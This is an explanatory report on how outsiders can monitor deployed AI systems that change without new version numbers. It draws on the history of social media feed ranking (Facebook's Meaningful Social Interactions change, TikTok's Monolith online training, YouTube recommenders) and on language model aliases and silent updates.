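# Monitoring AI systems that change without new versions: what the record of social media feeds shows for language models

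## What it means for a deployed system to change without a new version

A recommender system is software that uses predictions learned from past behaviour to choose and order the items a user sees. The feeds of Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) are all recommender systems. Their operators retrain them on new data, some within minutes and others far more slowly, and adjust the rules that use these predictions to order posts. The feed a user sees in April has no version number to distinguish it from the one they saw in March. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also change after release, sometimes without a change of name. Anyone who wants to know whether such a system has become more harmful must first work out whether it is still the same system.

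Feeds have posed this problem for much longer than chatbots. Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006, and more than a billion people joined the network over the next decade, according to *Building a Better News Feed for You* by Adam Mosseri (2016), who ran the product at the time. Meta, Facebook's parent company, now says it ranks Feed for more than 2 billion people. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reported 3.64 billion daily users for the Associated Press, but that figure overstates the audience for feeds because it covers all of Meta's main apps, including the messaging services Messenger and WhatsApp. Even by the lower figure, billions of people have used these machine-learning systems for years while engineers kept changing them, which is the reason to take feeds as a precedent. The parallel has limits, since a feed selects among posts that people wrote, while a language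 model composes its own answers.

### How a feed puts posts in order

A feed ranking system gathers candidate posts, predicts what the user will do with each one, and adds up the predictions for each post. Facebook (2021) described its version in some detail.

The system first collects every post that the user's friends, groups and followed pages have made since the user's last visit. It adds older posts the user never reached, and posts the user has already seen that have since started a conversation among friends. The total averages more than 1,000 posts per user per day. A lightweight model then cuts the list to about 500, so that slower, more accurate models have fewer posts to process.

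For each remaining post, those models estimate the probability that the user will take a particular action, such as liking, commenting on or sharing it. Their inputs, which engineers call signals, include the type of post, its age and how often the user has interacted with its author. Meta says that Feed now draws on thousands of signals and more than 100 prediction models.

The last step turns many predictions into one number:

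score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₖ × pₖ)

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of one action, such as a like, and w₁ is its ranking weight, which sets how much a predicted like adds to the score. The system sorts the posts by score, then makes a final pass to vary the mix, so that a user does not get one video after another. In Facebook's notation, the weights can differ between users, because some express themselves through likes and seldom comment. Weights can also be negative. In the ranking code that the AI company xAI published for X in 2026, predicted blocks, mutes and reports lower a post's score, according to a copy of the documentation on Mintlify.

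A model learns the probabilities from data, and they can be right or wrong about whether a user will comment, but people choose the weights. Facebook said it based its weights on surveys asking users which interactions they found meaningful and which posts were worth their time. Data on who comments cannot settle how much a comment should count, so a change of weights is a change in what the company wants from the feed.

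### Versions, snapshots and aliases

A version is a state of a system to which its maker has given a public identifier, such as a number or a date. A snapshot is a saved, fixed copy of a model. An alias is a model name that stays the same even if the provider points it to a different snapshot. Google Cloud, for example, offers auto-updated aliases that always point to the latest stable Gemini model. A researcher who tests a snapshot can repeat the test on the same model a year later, whereas an alias may point to a different model by then.

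An unversioned change is a change in a deployed system's behavior that is not marked by a new public version identifier, whether or not anyone announced it. A silent update is a change that affects users and that the provider does not publicly disclose. The two terms are easy to confuse, and two real cases show why both are needed.

In January 2018, Facebook announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that it would start to favour posts likely to set off conversations between friends, a change built around a measure called Meaningful Social Interactions. It told publishers to expect less reach and traffic. Although the change was public, the announcement included no version number or ranking weights and gave the timing only as "over the next few months".

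*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what language model providers disclose, first describes a silent update much as above, as a material change without public disclosure. To score providers, it uses a stricter definition that requires the disclosure to link the change to a specific named version and an effective date. Facebook's announcement included neither, so under this definition its change would count as silent after all. The stricter standard suits language models, which have named versions. Applied to feeds, it would make nearly every change silent and would no longer separate a change that a company explains in a blog post from one that it tells nobody about. That difference matters in practice because an announcement gives outside researchers at least a rough idea of when to look.

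The other case is a model name that stays the same while the model behind it changes. Google pointed its alias gemini-flash-latest to gemini-3-flash-preview on 21 January 2026, and to gemini-3.5-flash on 19 May. A developer whose program requested gemini-flash-latest got a different model after each switch without editing any code. Each new model had its own public identifier, and Google's change log dates both switches, so the changes were neither unversioned nor silent. If Google had moved the alias to an unnamed model and logged nothing, the change would have been both unversioned and silent, though the developer's experience would have been the same.

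A precise-looking name does not guarantee a fixed model either. Google released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026, and by 8 October it was routing requests for that model to gemini-3.8-flash, again recording the change in the log. Abraham and Bucknall found that the Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Of the nine providers they examined, only two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently refers to.

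A system's behaviour can also change while its model stays fixed. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the model behind each Claude identifier will remain constant for the life of that identifier. The promise covers the model's parameters, the learned numbers inside it (also called weights, but unrelated to ranking weights). Anthropic says that updates to the request router, the safety classifiers and the logic that picks each word from the model's predictions occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Such a difference is an unversioned change because the identifier stays the same. It is also a silent update if users feel it and Anthropic does not disclose it specifically, since a general warning that updates happen does not tell users when one has occurred.

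### Why this month's feed differs from last month's

Suppose a user, Maria, has a feed of two posts, a holiday photo from her cousin and an article from the local newspaper. The system predicts only likes and comments, and gives a like a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 4. The model predicts a 0.30 probability that Maria will like the photo and a 0.05 probability that she will comment on it. For the article, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.08. The photo scores 0.50 and the article 0.42, so the photo comes first. A month later the cousin and the newspaper post similar things, and this time the article comes first. Any one of three events could have caused the switch.

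| What happened | Score of the photo | Score of the article | Top post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month | 1 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.50 | 1 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.42 | Photo |
| The company retrained the model | 1 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.50 | 1 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.12 = 0.58 | Article |
| Engineers doubled the comment weight | 1 × 0.30 + 8 × 0.05 = 0.70 | 1 × 0.10 + 8 × 0.08 = 0.74 | Article |
| Maria took to commenting on the news | 1 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.50 | 1 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.12 = 0.58 | Article |

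After retraining, the model gives Maria a higher chance of commenting on an article because it has learned from other people's recent behaviour, though she has done nothing new herself. When engineers double the comment weight, the predictions stay the same but the order of the posts flips. In the last row, the company has changed nothing. Maria has spent the month arguing under the newspaper's posts, and the old model takes those comments as input, so its estimate of her chance of commenting has risen. A change in content would work the same way, since a duller photo from the cousin would earn fewer predicted likes and could lose its place.

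The rows for retraining and for Maria's new habit contain identical numbers, so even someone with the full score sheet could not tell the two apart. Someone with a snapshot of last month's model could do so by running it on this month's signals. It would give 0.08 for a comment on the article if retraining was responsible, and 0.12 if Maria's habit was. Only the company holds both the old model and her data. An outside researcher sees the same article above the same photo in all three cases.

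Separating these causes is the central difficulty of monitoring, and the remedy depends on which cause produced the change. A company can restore an old weight or an old model, but it has nothing to roll back if its users have changed, even though the feed they now get may be bad for them. Real feeds also mix the causes. Maria's comments become training data for the next model, and an article in the top position attracts comments it would not have drawn lower down.

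Changes to ranking weights alone are frequent enough to make it hard to tell why a feed has changed. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, writing soon after Twitter published its ranking weights in 2023, noted that platforms tend to adjust such numbers often and that Twitter's file had already changed once. Facebook's internal papers, which the former product manager Frances Haugen gave to Congress, suggest that Facebook also made frequent changes. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, list a launch note on reducing the influence of angry reactions, two memos on changes to the Meaningful Social Interactions measure in 2020, and a discussion of whether a sticker in a comment should count for less. In another post, an employee laments the loss of an internal tool that explained why a given post ranked where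 it did, so tracing a ranking to its cause was evidently not easy inside the company either.

Outsiders can still find some evidence of whether a system has changed. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, collected 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations and found that reactions to them fell by about 78% over those years. A change in content did not seem to explain the fall, since the publishers were posting more, if anything. Nor did a change in users, since Facebook's user base had not shrunk, other social networks did not show comparable declines, and reactions to 21 pages unconnected with news, among them Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League, rose by 78% in the same period. The decline in reactions to news stopped around the 2024 election and began to reverse as Meta gave up its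 policy of demoting political content. The researchers concluded that Facebook's algorithm had reduced the visibility of news.

The evidence for that conclusion is strong, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers could not count views directly for every post, so they used reactions as a proxy. The comparison pages may also have gained from the change under study, because space in the feed is limited, as Mosseri pointed out in 2018, and demoting news leaves more room for football. If so, the gap between the two groups overstates what news lost, although the 78% fall does not depend on the comparison. The method also separates changes in content and users only from changes in the algorithm as a whole, so it cannot show how much of the fall came from new weights and how much from retrained models.

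### What a monitor has to find out

Anyone who monitors a system like this, inside or outside the company, has to find out whether it changed, how its behaviour changed, and whether the change harmed anyone.

People can tell whether the system changed if someone keeps records. Elon Musk pledged in 2023 to keep Twitter's published code current. Social Media Today reports that the company never did, although it apparently revised the weights file early on. When X published new code in January 2026, Musk promised a new release every four weeks with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land (2026). Dated releases like these would come close to a version history, if the published code matches the code X runs.

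Even a complete list of changes would not show which ones mattered. Talaga and colleagues gathered 399 policy announcements that Facebook and Meta made between 2016 and 2025. Their statistical search for abrupt shifts in reactions to news over the same years found eleven. Many of the announcements presumably had no bearing on news, so the two numbers do not give a success rate. But nobody could have picked out the eleven shifts by reading the announcements. Finding out how a system's behaviour changed requires measuring that behaviour repeatedly over time.

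Showing that a change harmed users requires evidence about the users themselves. The collapse in reactions to news may have left Facebook's users less well informed. It was especially steep for low-quality outlets, so it may also have spared some users unreliable news. Reaction counts cannot show which of these happened, because they do not measure what users learned or believed. To attribute harm to the change, a monitor would also need to know how the same people would have fared on the old feed, which no outside researcher could run.

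## How TikTok, YouTube and Facebook retrain and adjust their feeds

Even the company may be unable to run an old feed again, depending on how it trains its models and how much of them it keeps. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has published an unusually detailed account of a system that changes by the minute. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender system designed for online training, which means it keeps training while in use, on data that users have just produced.

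They built it because users' interests change much faster than most of what machine-learning models learn. They argue that the patterns of language and of visible objects barely change over centuries, while a user's interest can shift from one topic to another within a minute. A model trained on last week's clicks is therefore already somewhat out of date.

Liu and colleagues name BytePlus Recommend, which ByteDance sells to other businesses, as the product that uses Monolith. They give short-video ranking as a typical use for such a system but never mention TikTok, so their paper doesn't establish that TikTok's own feed runs on Monolith. It is still good evidence of what ByteDance could build and run by 2022.

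### From a like to a changed model

A Monolith model has two sets of parameters. The sparse parameters are tables that give each user, each video and anything else with an ID its own row of numbers, called an embedding. One production model had around 1,000 such tables. The dense parameters are the weights of a neural network that all users share. ByteDance keeps one copy of both sets on training servers, which update it, and another on serving servers, which use it to make predictions for users.

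When a user likes a video, Monolith logs the like in one queue and the features, meaning the facts about the user and the video that the model takes as inputs, in another. A program called the joiner matches the two using a key unique to each request. A user may buy a product days after first seeing it, so the joiner moves features that go unmatched for too long from memory to disk. Each match becomes a training example, made up of the inputs and the user's response. Videos that users ignore also become examples, and there are far more of them, so Monolith trains on only a sample of them and corrects its predictions for the sampling.

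The example then enters a third queue, from which it can go to online or batch training. In online training, a worker machine reads it straight from the queue, calculates how the parameters should change and updates the training servers. In batch training, examples pile up in storage and the workers process them in bulk. ByteDance uses batch training when engineers have changed a model's architecture and need to retrain it on historical data.

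Finally, the training servers send updated parameters to the serving servers. The models usually take up several terabytes, too much to copy whole each time, so the training servers track which IDs' embeddings have changed since the last transfer and send only those embeddings, about once a minute. Users get the new predictions immediately, without a pause in service. The dense parameters change more slowly, so ByteDance transfers them once a day, when traffic is lowest.

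Liu and colleagues give an example in which 100,000 IDs are updated each minute. Each ID's embedding has 1,024 numbers of four bytes each, or about 4 KB in total, so the system transfers about 400 MB a minute, well under a thousandth of the whole model.

Under this schedule, some of the embeddings in the model in service are a minute old, while its neural network may be almost a day old. Liu and colleagues accepted the mismatch because they saw no conspicuous loss of quality from it. A single version number would therefore not quite describe the model, even inside the company.

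### How much the speed is worth

Liu and colleagues tested whether fast updates improve accuracy, which they measured by AUC. This is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen item that the user clicked than to a randomly chosen item that the user ignored. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect prediction gives 100%.

The researchers simulated online training on a public dataset of seven days of ad clicks. They trained a model on the first five days in one batch, then split the last two days into 10, 50 or 100 slices, roughly equivalent to updating the model every five hours, every hour or every half-hour. The model made predictions for each slice before training on it. For comparison, they tested batch-trained models on the same slices.

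| Time between updates | AUC, online training | AUC, batch training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% | 0.24 points |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% | 0.34 points |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% | 0.37 points |

The slowest schedule produced most of the gain, and cutting the update interval from an hour to 30 minutes raised the online model's AUC by only 0.02 points. The simulation did not include updates every minute.

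ByteDance also ran a live A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users a changed system and compares them with the rest. On one of its advertising models, online training improved AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. Liu and colleagues do not report either model's AUC or the age of the batch-trained model, so it is hard to say why the live gain was so much larger than the simulated one. The result convinced them to update their production models as often as their hardware allowed.

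### What remains of an old model

ByteDance saves a snapshot of all the training servers once a day so that it can restore a server that fails. Liu and colleagues had expected to need snapshots more often, but they explain why daily ones were enough. If a model is spread over 1,000 servers and each has a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, one will fail about every ten days. With 15 million daily users spread evenly across the servers, ByteDance would lose one day's feedback from 15,000 users each time.

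Between snapshots, new values overwrite old ones, and the published design does not archive the old ones. This suggests that ByteDance could not reload the exact model that served users at, say, 3.17 on a Tuesday afternoon, though Liu and colleagues do not say so and ByteDance may keep records they do not describe. Someone investigating a complaint about that afternoon would have to use a snapshot from up to a day earlier, if ByteDance still had one. Liu and colleagues do not say how long the company keeps snapshots.

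A company that kept every embedding update along with its daily snapshots could in principle rebuild the model as it was at any minute of the day. Storage space is not obviously an obstacle, since at 400 MB a minute, a day of updates would take about 576 GB, less than one copy of a model of several terabytes. But ByteDance takes snapshots to recover from crashes, and it doesn't need the states in between for that.

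A day-old snapshot would be good enough for some questions. Liu and colleagues found that the previous day's model worked "embarrassingly well", so a snapshot would probably show whether the system favoured one broad type of video over another. It would be much less reliable for reconstructing what one user saw during an hour of breaking news.

To save memory, Monolith deletes the embeddings of IDs that have been inactive for a set time and creates none for IDs that have appeared too rarely. This adds to the difficulty of testing from outside, because a researcher's new test account might spend its first sessions without an embedding of its own and get a different feed from an established user with the same tastes.

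### YouTube and language models

YouTube's engineers had first solved part of the stale-data problem years earlier, without minute-by-minute training. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes one model that narrows millions of videos to a few hundred and another that ranks those. Interest in a new video tends to rise and fall quickly, but training on several weeks of viewing taught the model a video's average popularity over that period. The engineers therefore gave the model the age of each training example as an input and set that age to zero for live recommendations, which made it better at recommending new uploads.

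*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a later YouTube ranking model that predicts both engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, such as likes. As at Facebook, people chose the ranking weights. YouTube's engineers tuned them by hand to balance the two goals.

Since 2025 YouTube has also used language models to find videos. In *PLUM*, He, Heldt and colleagues (2025) explain how they adapted one. They gave each video a "semantic ID", a short string of tokens derived from its content, so that similar videos have similar IDs. They then continued training the model on YouTube's data and taught it to generate the IDs of videos a user is likely to want next, much as a chatbot generates words.

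YouTube's recommendations could also shift if the company moved its recommender to a newer underlying language model, even if viewers' habits and the ranking weights stayed the same. The new model might group videos differently or cover some subjects more fully than others.

### Facebook and Instagram

Hazelwood, Bird and colleagues (2018) reported in *Applied Machine Learning at Facebook* that the company retrained its News Feed models every day, in runs that took many hours. This schedule is slower and older than Monolith's, and after eight years it is not a reliable guide to current practice.

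The number of models matters as well as how often they are retrained. Meta's engineers reported in *Journey to 1000 Models* (2025) that Instagram was running more than 1,000 recommendation models, and that they had built a central register of what each one was for. If each model retrained just once a day, Instagram would make over 365,000 model updates a year. A public list of these updates would be of little use. An internal register is more promising, because an investigator with access could at least find out which models were running when a problem began.

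### Changes that people launch

Engineers set the schedule for these updates, and the training then runs without anyone deciding on each one. Other changes start when someone proposes a new ranking weight, a new model design or a rule that demotes some type of post. The company typically tests the change on some of its users and launches it to the rest if it likes the results. These launches tend to leave a dated document that states the change's purpose, even if the public never sees it.

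Facebook's internal papers include many documents on feed changes besides the 2018 Meaningful Social Interactions measure. Cameron and colleagues list an experiment in demoting troll-like comments, a launch meant to show people more political content worth their time, and a timeline of demotion experiments from the second half of 2020. Some changes applied only in certain places. One ranking experiment aimed to reduce inflammatory posts and misinformation in high-risk countries such as Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. A researcher watching feeds in Germany could not have noticed it. By Cameron and colleagues' summary, Facebook's internal advice was to be "not very" transparent about demotions in such countries.

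Platforms seldom publish how many changes they launch. In the January 2019 post that announced its demotion of conspiracy videos, YouTube said it had made hundreds of changes to its recommendations in the previous year. Even 200 a year would be about four a week.

Companies run far more experiments than that. Gupta, Kohavi and colleagues (2019) reported in *Top Challenges from the First Practical Online Controlled Experiments Summit* that thirteen organisations, including Facebook, Google and Twitter, had together tested more than 100,000 experimental treatments in a year. That total covers all their products, including search engines and taxi apps, so only some of the treatments were for feeds. But each experiment on a feed gives some users a different system from other users before any change is launched.

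A launch also changes what the model learns in later automatic training. If a platform demotes troll-like comments, users see and reply to fewer of them, and the next model trains on that calmer behaviour. The effect can keep growing for some time after the launch without any further decision, so comparing the week before with the week after may miss much of it.

### Retraining TikTok for the United States

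Retraining TikTok's feed was a public promise. A 2024 US law required ByteDance to give up TikTok's US business or face a ban, partly because Congress feared that the Chinese government could manipulate what the app's 170 million American users saw. In January 2026, a joint venture took over the US business, with American investors holding a majority and ByteDance keeping 19.9%. ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the venture.

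Fortune (2025) reported in December that, according to a staff memo, the venture would retrain the algorithm on US user data to protect the feed from outside manipulation, while users would continue "enjoying the same experience as today". On 22 January the venture announced that it "will retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on that data, in a statement published by one of its investors, the private equity firm Silver Lake. By 6 March its general counsel had told the White House that the work was under way.

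In *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel relied on that letter to conclude that a ban on TikTok on federal devices did not cover the new venture's app. The office reasoned that ByteDance could no longer count as the app's developer because the venture was revising its most critical component. In its summary, the office wrote that the venture "has revised" the algorithm, although the letter it quotes describes work still in progress.

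Markey (2026), a US senator, complained in May that the venture had published neither a timetable nor a status report. He asked whether the retraining covered the whole core recommendation system or only parts, whether the data included users' behaviour or just their profile details, and when the new models would go into service.

Given Monolith's design, "retraining" could mean that engineers discard ByteDance's learned parameters and train a new model in batches on American data, or that ByteDance's model keeps learning from American users. If TikTok uses online training, the model was already learning from them every day before the sale. Neither kind of retraining would by itself change the ranking weights or the rules for assembling a feed.

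Public descriptions of TikTok do not show whether it keeps updating its model's parameters as people use the app. The Supreme Court wrote in 2025 that each interaction, such as watching a video or leaving a comment, lets the system tailor the feed further. A model with fixed parameters could do that too, because a user's latest actions are among its inputs.

The venture has also promised to review the algorithm's source code. Markey cites a Justice Department official's estimate that TikTok's algorithms contain two billion lines of code, and Oracle's estimate that a review would take three years. ByteDance could supply many updates in that time. Reviewers would also miss what the system has learned from data, including which videos it tends to recommend, because that is stored in the model's parameters.

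People also disagree about how separate the American system is. *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (Ballou, 2026), a court filing for two investors in TikTok's competitors and an anonymous former ByteDance employee, alleges that the American and global businesses still share machine-learning models. The venture describes itself as independent of ByteDance. The petitioners have a financial interest in the case and the venture has an interest in looking independent, so neither account can replace an outside inspection. If the allegation is right, a change ByteDance makes for the rest of the world could still reach American feeds.

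According to *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend*, some users found their feeds full of irrelevant foreign videos soon after the sale, and one reported getting only videos in Russian, a language they did not speak. Other videos wrongly appeared to have no viewers. TikTok blamed an outage at an Oracle data centre, which would explain the missing viewers better than retraining would. But the venture had promised on 22 January to retrain the algorithm, and the press was reporting these problems by 26 January. Less than six weeks later, the venture described the retraining as under way. Outsiders did not know when it had started, so they could not rule it out as a cause of the irrelevant videos.

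## Facebook's 2018 Meaningful Social Interactions change

In 2018, Facebook made a major change to its feed, called Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI). Outsiders eventually learned when the change began, what numbers the engineers chose, and what the company's own researchers found afterwards. They still don't know these things about TikTok's feed. The details come from Frances Haugen's internal papers, a collection of more than 1,300 documents according to Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*.

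### A formula in little over a month

Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less during 2017. They also wrote fewer original posts, continuing a years-long decline, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz based on internal memos. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that staff "never really figured out" the cause, though they suspected that video and other professional content was part of it.

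In November 2017 the News Feed team made meaningful interactions its goal and had a little over a month to decide how much a like should count relative to a comment, as Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article on the internal notes. The team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of Facebook's largest countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, which they saw as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's own friends.

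The team also used experiments that had given some people's posts slightly more likes and other people's slightly more comments. From these it estimated how many more posts each kind of feedback would prompt people to write. The formula therefore combined what users said they found meaningful with what kept them posting.

A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that before launch the company ran three tests of the new scale, at different strengths, on some of its users. She also said that MSI was not a "sea change", because the old ranking already took likes, comments and shares into account.

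Facebook announced the change on 11 January 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented it as a sacrifice for users' well-being and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Facebook was also responding to a fall in comments, a less publicised motive.

### What each interaction was worth

The note that Metz describes gives these points for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction | Points |
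|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The reaction emojis were love, haha, wow, sad and angry, and all five earned the same points. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare counted as significant if it had a photo or video. Facebook could multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Hagey and Horwitz give different values for events, 5 points for replying to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP, so the documents may describe more than one version of the scale.

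These points counted interactions after they happened. Facebook used the total to judge how well the feed was doing, and ranked posts to raise that total.

The scale did not consider what a comment said, so five words of abuse counted as much as five words of congratulation. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the user research looked limited because the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

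Suppose a wedding photo collects 60 likes. An article about a parking charge collects four long, angry comments and six angry reactions, while a clip of a rude politician collects 20 angry reactions and no comments. All the interactions are between friends, so their points count in full. The last column shows the same posts with the angry reaction worth zero points, the value Facebook gave it in 2020, and everything else unchanged.

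| Post | Points in early 2018 | Points with the angry reaction at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding photo | 60 × 1 = 60 | 60 |
| Parking article | (4 × 30) + (6 × 5) = 150 | 4 × 30 = 120 |
| Politician clip | 20 × 5 = 100 | 0 |

The parking article, with ten interactions, scores far higher than a photo with 60. If angry reactions earn no points, the clip falls to the bottom, but the article still has twice the photo's score because most of its points came from comments. The fix therefore works on posts that draw only angry reactions but does little about posts that people argue under.

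The closeness multiplier would have helped more if strangers had made every comment and reaction on the parking article. The article would then have scored 45 points and ranked below the photo. But seven long comments between strangers would score 63, so a slightly longer quarrel would still have put the article above the photo.

### Points from further down the chain

The feed also took into account what Facebook called "downstream MSI". Hagey and Horwitz explain that a post was more likely to appear in someone's feed if the system calculated that people would comment on it or share it as it moved along a chain of reshares.

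Suppose Maria's feed has two posts, her cousin's photo and a political video. In this invented example, the system predicts that her own interactions will be worth 6 points for the photo and 2 for the video. It also predicts a 5% chance that she will reshare the video, and that a reshare would bring in 200 points from people further along the chain. Downstream MSI adds 5% of 200, or 10 points, to the video's score. The video therefore ranks first with 12 points because of how people she may never meet are likely to respond, even though Maria is expected to interact with it less.

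This credit favoured material that spreads well among strangers, although the formula was meant to bring friends closer together. Facebook's researchers found misinformation, "toxicity" (their term for hostile content) and violence "inordinately prevalent among reshares". They concluded that the heavy weight on reshared material was amplifying angry voices.

### Better metrics, worse feeds

The change worked by the measures Facebook cared about most. Hagey and Horwitz report that tests in August 2018 showed it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Metz reports that an internal note from November 2019 called MSI "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, including revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds. Hagey and Horwitz, however, report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Both accounts could be right if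 people spent less time on Facebook but more of that time looking at their feeds.

The change benefited users too. According to one memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances.

But Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly during the summer of 2018, and many said the quality of their feeds had fallen. Someone watching only the number of daily users would have missed this, because people can keep visiting a feed they like less. Cameron and colleagues list a related internal study in which Facebook surveyed a holdout group after adjusting the MSI measure in mid-2018. A holdout group is a set of randomly chosen users who don't receive a change for a long time.

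That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that MSI rewarded divisive posts. He cited a BuzzFeed list, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters were attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, so Peretti had a reason to dislike the new ranking. But he was also admitting that his company's most successful material was bad, and he said his staff felt pressure to make more of it.

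In November 2018 a Facebook researcher tested the complaint. Links to BuzzFeed received more clicks when the posts containing them had more negative comments, and the researcher found that the pattern was widespread among 13 other popular publishers and sites. This correlation does not prove that MSI produced the clicks, since a divisive subject could attract both readers and hostile comments under any ranking. The warning about incentives in the researcher's memo did not depend on MSI being the cause. If hostility brings traffic, some publishers will seek it out, and the researcher expected them to do so "at the expense of their audience's wellbeing".

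In a report dated 1 April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that European political parties had told the company they had already adapted to the 2018 change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and attributed this to the algorithm. Spanish parties said they felt trapped in negative campaigning. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

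Dominik Batorski, who founded the Polish analytics firm Sotrender, later compared these complaints with public data for a Washington Post article, which Stars and Stripes (2021) republished. He found that the most shared party posts were more often negative after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. This supports the parties' claim that the change rewarded negative posts, but gives weaker support to their claim that they became more negative in response. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already turned negative in 2015 after losing elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. The 80% estimate may still be accurate, because Facebook's report did not name the party behind it and Batorski counted only official pages. However, the estimate is one team's recollection, and the team might prefer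 to blame an algorithm for its own tactics.

Facebook responded much faster to a drop in users caused by MSI than to angry and misleading posts. In April 2018, three months after launch, staff found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Facebook users on Android phones in India. By the end of September, about five months later, the company had identified 11 countries where it balanced MSI with more video, Metz reports.

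### The fixes Facebook refused and adopted

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. That month Facebook also introduced a way to demote posts with an unusually high share of angry reactions. In their Washington Post report on the documents, *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) could not establish where the company used this method or whether it helped.

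In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction, love and anger alike, from five times that of a like to four. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, low-quality news and posts against vaccines. By July staff were proposing to cut the weight of several reactions to that of a like or to zero. Managers dropped the worldwide version of the proposal at the last minute because they did not want to distinguish between emotions. The idea came up again later that year, but the weights did not change.

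Facebook usually dealt with a bad post by cutting its score, but this could fail on the posts that were spreading fastest. A data scientist discovered in 2019 that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion, and halving a score of a billion still left it high enough for the post to reach the top of a feed.

In spring 2020, Facebook made a more effective change by reducing the role of downstream MSI for health posts and "civic" posts (those about politics and public affairs), after early tests had shown that this slowed the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. Some countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar, already had it. In an April memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, Stepanov told colleagues that Zuckerberg was willing to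 test the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

Zuckerberg's condition made it hard to approve any fix that worked. An angry comment added as much to MSI as a friendly one, so a change that prevented quarrels would tend to lower the total, and that drop would look like a drawback. A fix could meet the condition only if calmer interactions made up the difference or if it prevented very few interactions.

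Facebook had the stronger option of removing the MSI model. Haugen's lawyers told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that internal teams had projected this would cut misinformation by 30–50%, according to a summary of the complaint in Just Security, a law and policy journal. Nobody outside Facebook can check how the teams reached this projection, but it suggests that they thought the problem went well beyond a single emoji.

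Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction to zero around the end of September 2020. It had earlier cut every reaction to 1.5 points, and at the same time as the change to anger it raised love and sad to 2. It also stopped counting single-character comments. Until then, a comment containing only a full stop had been worth 15 likes. Staff had considered both zero and half a point for anger, and a document they wrote that July mentions asking the communications department which would be "more externally defendable".

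According to Merrill and Oremus, the company's data scientists found that after this fix, users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change, despite fears that engagement would fall. This doesn't show how much engagement Stepanov's wider proposal would have lost, since that proposal concerned reshares.

The September change also meant that the same comments and reactions would earn different points than before, so MSI totals from before and after it are not directly comparable. Anyone using MSI to track the feed over several years would have to recalculate the old totals with the new weights.

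### From launch to disclosure

| Event | Date | Months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook launches MSI | 11 January 2018 | 0 |
| Users tell surveys that their feeds are worse | Summer 2018 | 5–7 |
| A researcher warns about negative comments and clicks | November 2018 | 10 |
| Researchers report the European parties' complaints | April 2019 | 15 |
| Facebook reduces downstream MSI for civic and health posts | Spring 2020 | 26–28 |
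| Facebook sets the angry reaction to zero | End of September 2020 | 32 |
| The Wall Street Journal publishes its findings | September 2021 | 44 |

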